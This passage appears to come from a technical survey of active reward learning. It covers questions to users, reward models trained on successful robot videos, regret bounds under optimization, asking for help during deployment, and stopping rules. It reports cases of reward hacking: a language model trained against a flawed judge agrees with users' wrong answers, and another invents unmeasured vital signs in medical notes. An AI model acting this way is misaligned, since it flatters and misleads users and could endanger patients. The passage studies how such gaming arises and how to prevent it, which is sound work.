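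However, the method depends on finding the right intent. Someone who packs a paintbrush may be packing art supplies in general or only painting supplies. GIFT picks one intent, and it doesn't yet estimate its confidence or abstain when unsure. An active learner could ask about the clay, which fits only the broader intent. The answer would distinguish the two intents, providing 1 bit of information if they were equally likely and the person answered reliably. Asking about watercolors wouldn't help, because they fit both intents. Amin and colleagues propose having the system ask the user questions in future work.

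Targeted questions are also the best general answer to the worry that some candidates are missing. Language models can propose features that the designer forgot, and the person's answers can narrow the longer list, although this takes more questions.

Comparing predicted answers with observed ones can also show that the right reward function is missing from the learner's candidates, but only in situations the learner has asked about. For example, a reward function can correctly predict every answer about paintbrushes and still be wrong about clay.

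### Judging a situation before meeting it

The simulated users who answered ReQueST's questions applied the same reward function to imagined and real events, so those tests couldn't show whether people judge the two differently.

A real person might give mud a penalty of 4 when asked a hypothetical question, then discover during deployment that it should be 9. If the detour has a penalty of 6, the robot would cross the mud, and each trip would be 3 points worse than the detour. Repeating the hypothetical question would only make the learner more confident in the wrong penalty.

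Inattention is one likely cause of such errors. Merker and colleagues describe how people neglect some features while teaching a robot, and someone who is only imagining a kitchen may be even more likely to forget the laptop on the counter.

The reply is to make the question as much like the real event as possible. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that people can judge a robot's behavior accurately without access to forces or touch. This supports showing people a recorded or simulated failure instead of describing one. Their argument is weaker evidence about moral choices, such as whether to divert a train, where a person's answer may depend on being responsible for the result.

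The learner can also repeat some of its hypothetical questions when the situations they describe arise in use. If people often change their answers, it should give less weight to the remaining hypothetical answers. This protects later trips, but the first error may already have happened by then.

### Being uncertain in the right places

If the learner's prior and its model of the person are correct, its 95% intervals will contain the true reward 95% of the time across many people. Its uncertainty is therefore unreliable mainly when the true reward isn't among the candidates or people's answers don't fit the model. Methods that only approximate the posterior can also be overconfident, as AVRIL was on gridworlds.

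Large reward models for robots are also limited by their training recordings, nearly all of which show success. Tian and colleagues tested three models that score a robot's performance from video. The test videos came mainly from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people at several sites run robots and score the results. For each pair of attempts at a task, the researchers checked whether each model preferred the same attempt as the human evaluator.

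| Type of task | Pairs ranked correctly by the three models |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 72% to 77% |
| Reorienting objects, pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52% to 62% |

Guessing would get 50% of the rankings right. In another recording, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl the robot had been instructed to avoid. All three models' scores kept rising as the lid moved toward the table.

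Tian and colleagues argue that a model with access only to good behavior cannot reliably estimate how often it mistakes bad behavior for good. They are answering the possible objection that these models need better estimates of their own uncertainty, and that collecting failures is too dangerous and expensive. Their argument also applies to a learner that asks where several networks disagree. If every network has learned from successful recordings that a moving lid means progress, they will all rate the collision as progress, and the learner won't ask about it.

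Examples of failure improved one of the three models, which uses a general-purpose vision-language model and can learn from examples in its prompt. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of them raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking up and pushing objects. Adding scores for each moment of the failed attempts raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the improvement doesn't show that the model would recognize failures on unfamiliar tasks.

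Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, went on to train a physical robot with such rewards. They adapted a reward model using failures from four sources:

- a person guiding the robot arm through a mistake
- the robot's own attempts
- videos of a person making mistakes by hand
- simulated mistakes

They then used each version of the reward model to train a robot arm to remove a lid, pour from a cup and stack cups, and tested it 20 times on each task. With the original reward model, the arm succeeded in 40% of trials on average. With the adapted models, it succeeded in 60% to 73.3%. Even adapting the model with inexpensive videos and simulations helped.

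In the cup-stacking task, training with the original reward model lowered the arm's success rate from 45% to 5%. That model gave about half the maximum score from the start because some cups were already stacked.

More failures didn't always help. Ten of the robot's own attempts per task improved the reward model about as much as five guided mistakes, but 20 attempts made it worse than it was without adaptation. This might be because training time increased with the amount of data. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared sources of failures, not rules for selecting individual ones, so their experiment doesn't test whether an active learner would have chosen better examples.

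An active learner can guard against confident errors by choosing some questions without relying on its uncertainty. If all of ReQueST's reward networks wrongly predict high reward for a collision, its search for the highest predicted reward could still find the collision and show it to the person.

### Small errors and large regret

A reward function can be accurate almost everywhere and still produce a terrible policy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) show this with a simple example in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A language model usually produces good outputs, with a true reward of 0, and occasionally bad ones, with a true reward of −1. The learned reward correctly gives the good outputs 0 but gives the bad ones a positive score.

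Suppose 1% of outputs are bad and the mistaken score is +1. The learned reward is exactly right for the other 99% of outputs, and its average squared error is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. Training then multiplies the probability of each output by exp(κ × learned reward) and rescales, where κ (kappa) is the strength of the optimization:

| Strength κ | Share of outputs that are bad |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1% |
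| 2 | 7% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 99.6% |

The average true reward falls from −0.01 to almost −1. Testing the learned reward on more outputs from the original model wouldn't give much warning of this drop, because its average error on those outputs is small.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

Regret ≤ (κ/2) × coverage factor × error

Here regret includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The error is the variance of the difference between the true and learned rewards over the distribution from which the learner draws its questions. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how often an optimized model would produce an output to how often the learner would ask about it. It accounts for models optimized for the learned reward, the true reward and mixtures of the two.

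At κ = 10, training makes the bad outputs about 100 times as common as in the original model. A learner that asks about ordinary outputs therefore has a coverage factor of about 100, and the bound on regret is about 20. That bound is useless when the true reward never falls below −1.

*Pointwise or Pairwise (2026)* proves a limit in the other direction. Whatever method a learner uses, there is some true reward for which its regret is likely to be of the order

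√(Cε) + R_max √(C log|F| / N)

C is a coverage coefficient based on averages, ε is the approximation error of the candidates, R_max is the largest reward, |F| is the number of candidates and N is the amount of data. More data reduces the second term but not the first. This is a worst-case result, so a particular learner may do much better, but small error alone can't guarantee that it will.

Experiments with robots also show that a reward model's test score can be a poor predictor of the robot's success after training. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues compared the two for 15 combinations of reward model and task, using recorded attempts to score the reward models. The correlation was 0.40 when the score measured how well the reward model ranked attempts and 0.24 when it measured how well the model recognized success, and neither was statistically significant. The scores were enough to identify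 the broken reward for stacking cups, but not to reliably predict which of the better reward models would produce the best robot.

The best way to address this gap is to ask about the outputs that an optimized policy would produce. Envelope sampling, a method from Dandapanthula and colleagues, starts with all the reward functions within a set distance of the current one. For each output, it finds the highest probability that training on any of these functions could give that output. It then selects outputs to ask about in proportion to these probabilities, which gives the smallest possible coverage factor for that set of reward functions.

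In a version of the construction where 100 different bad outputs share the 1%, a learner sampling from the original model needs about 52,000 labels on average to see them all. With strong enough optimization, envelope sampling needs at most about 1,500 labels to find them with 95% confidence.

They tested the method on trivia questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. A language model on its own agreed with the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The judge that supplied its reward gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user, and optimizing for those scores raised that rate to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after 256 corrections to the judge's scores on ordinary answers, but it fell to 2.1% when envelope sampling chose the 256 corrections. Each question had only two possible answers, so they calculated the effect of training exactly.

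In a second test, a language model wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so the model could raise its score by inventing vital signs, such as a pulse that nobody had measured. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes, then trained the model for 128 steps.

| | Before training | Judge corrected with ordinary notes | Judge corrected with envelope sampling |
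|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least three invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Another language model rated the notes' quality and flagged invented details, so the test doesn't show what physicians would think. The theory also assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the current one, which designers usually can't verify. Even so, the results are good evidence for choosing questions with the later optimization in mind. Information Directed Reward Learning does something similar when it updates its candidate policies between questions.

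### Asking during deployment

If nobody can describe a situation in advance, the robot can ask about it when it arises. The person then judges a real event instead of an imagined one, and the designer doesn't have to predict it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model a robot that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Each action carries some chance of catastrophe, or irreparable harm. The robot can't observe these chances and can only learn what the mentor would do. It aims to get through T steps almost as safely as the mentor would, while asking less and less often.

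They first prove that this is impossible in general. Their construction divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice in one section reveals nothing about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and a wrong action carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. A robot that asks once in each of 1,000 sections has to guess in the other 9,000. It will take about 450,000 wrong actions and have about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though the mentor would have faced no risk.

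The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that a standard algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. Advice must also carry over between similar situations, so that using the mentor's action from state s′ in state s adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two states. The robot then goes through these steps:

1. Predict the mentor's action with a standard learning algorithm, which also asks at random now and then.
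2. Find the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that action.
3. If it is too far away, ask the mentor, follow the advice and store the new state. Otherwise, take the predicted action.

The learning algorithm limits how many wrong actions the robot takes, and the distance test limits the risk from each one. As the number of steps T grows, the robot's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero.

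Avoiding catastrophe is not enough if the robot also has a job to do. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to environments where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the robot. Its average reward per step approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly as

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

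where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Leaving out constants, a robot would ask on 3% of its first million steps if one number described its state. It would ask on 46% with eight numbers, as in Lunar Lander, and on 93% with 100. With eight numbers, T would have to reach 10¹⁸ to bring the rate down to 10%. These are worst-case rates, and a robot whose days are all similar should need less help.

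The distance test also has to recognize which situations are alike in the ways that matter. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 and 3.1 mm on an X-ray are usually about equally worrying, but a measure based on size would fail if the risk jumped at 3 mm. GIFT's results show how easily a test based on appearance can fail. A broomstick looks like a paintbrush, so a robot using such a test might pack it without asking. Even the best threshold chosen in hindsight didn't fix this in GIFT's tests, because the threshold doesn't change which objects look alike.

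Even a good test doesn't help if the answer comes too late. In the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed for a comparison, a car at 30 meters per second covers 90 to 150 meters. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor, which does nothing when its inputs look unfamiliar and otherwise follows a baseline policy. This requires a safe way of doing nothing, and stopping is safe for a robot vacuum but not for a car in the fast lane.

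A robot can also become confident too early and stop asking. *To Defer or Not to Defer? (2026)* measures this problem in programs that either accept a language model's answer or send the question to an expert. The programs get feedback only on the questions they send. If the language model happens to do well at first on one group of questions, a program may stop sending those to the expert and never discover that it overestimated the model.

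In 100 runs on one set of math problems, a program that relied on its average estimates had regret ranging from 11 to 10,658, and the runs that consulted the expert less often tended to have more regret. A cautious program avoided this problem by consulting the expert until the lower end of its confidence interval, not just its best estimate, was high enough.

A robot can ask some questions during deployment instead of beforehand if it recognizes unfamiliar situations and can wait safely for an answer. But this won't prevent irreversible harm when the robot fails to recognize that it should ask.

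### What a stopping rule can certify

Before deployment, the learner needs a reason to stop asking. Different stopping rules support different conclusions:

| The learner stops when | What this certifies | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| No question has much information gain | No single available question is likely to teach it much | The model of how the person answers |
| The largest value at risk is below z, as in ActiveVaR | In each state it checked, the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding z | The prior, the model of the person and the dynamics |
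| Maximum regret is zero | The policy is optimal for every reward function still considered possible | The true reward is one of them, and every answer was correct |
| Villin and colleagues' bound is low in every listed environment | Regret is low in those environments | The features and the expert's reliability |
| m trial episodes contain no failure | With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/m | The trials resemble deployment, and someone would notice a failure |

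Low information gain is the weakest reason to stop asking questions. The learner may have found out everything that matters, or the remaining questions may just be uninformative. For example, if none of them involves lava, the answers won't tell the learner about the reward for lava.

A value-at-risk threshold limits the loss in each state separately. On a board with 64 states, each might have a 5% chance of a loss above z. If these chances were independent, at least one state would exceed the limit with 96% probability. Losses in neighboring states usually rise and fall together, so the probability would be lower. But a designer who wants a guarantee for the whole board still has to calculate the chance that every state stays within the limit.

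Villin and colleagues' bound covers every environment on the list, but it depends on the true reward weights, so the learner can only estimate it. The amount of data needed before the bound applies also depends on those weights, although the learner can calculate a looser limit on that amount without knowing them.

Trial episodes don't rely on the learner's posterior, so they can reveal errors that the learner is confident about. If m trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/m, which approximates the largest p for which (1 − p)^m is at least 5%. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the designer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. At that rate, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips could still have 10 failures, and the bound doesn't cover how much damage each one does. The trials also have to be new episodes that weren't used in training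 or in choosing the questions.

A designer can combine the last approach with a limit on expected loss. Suppose the expected loss is at most z in situations that the questions cover, and at most L in all others. If the other situations make up at most a fraction p of episodes, then for z ≤ L

Expected loss per episode ≤ (1 − p)z + pL

With p at 0.1%, z at 0.5 and L at 80, the limit is about 0.58. If L is a million, the limit is about 1,000, and more questions about the covered situations can reduce it by at most 0.5. To lower it further, the designer would have to make the uncovered situations rarer or limit the damage in them, for example by having the robot stop safely or keeping a person ready to take over.
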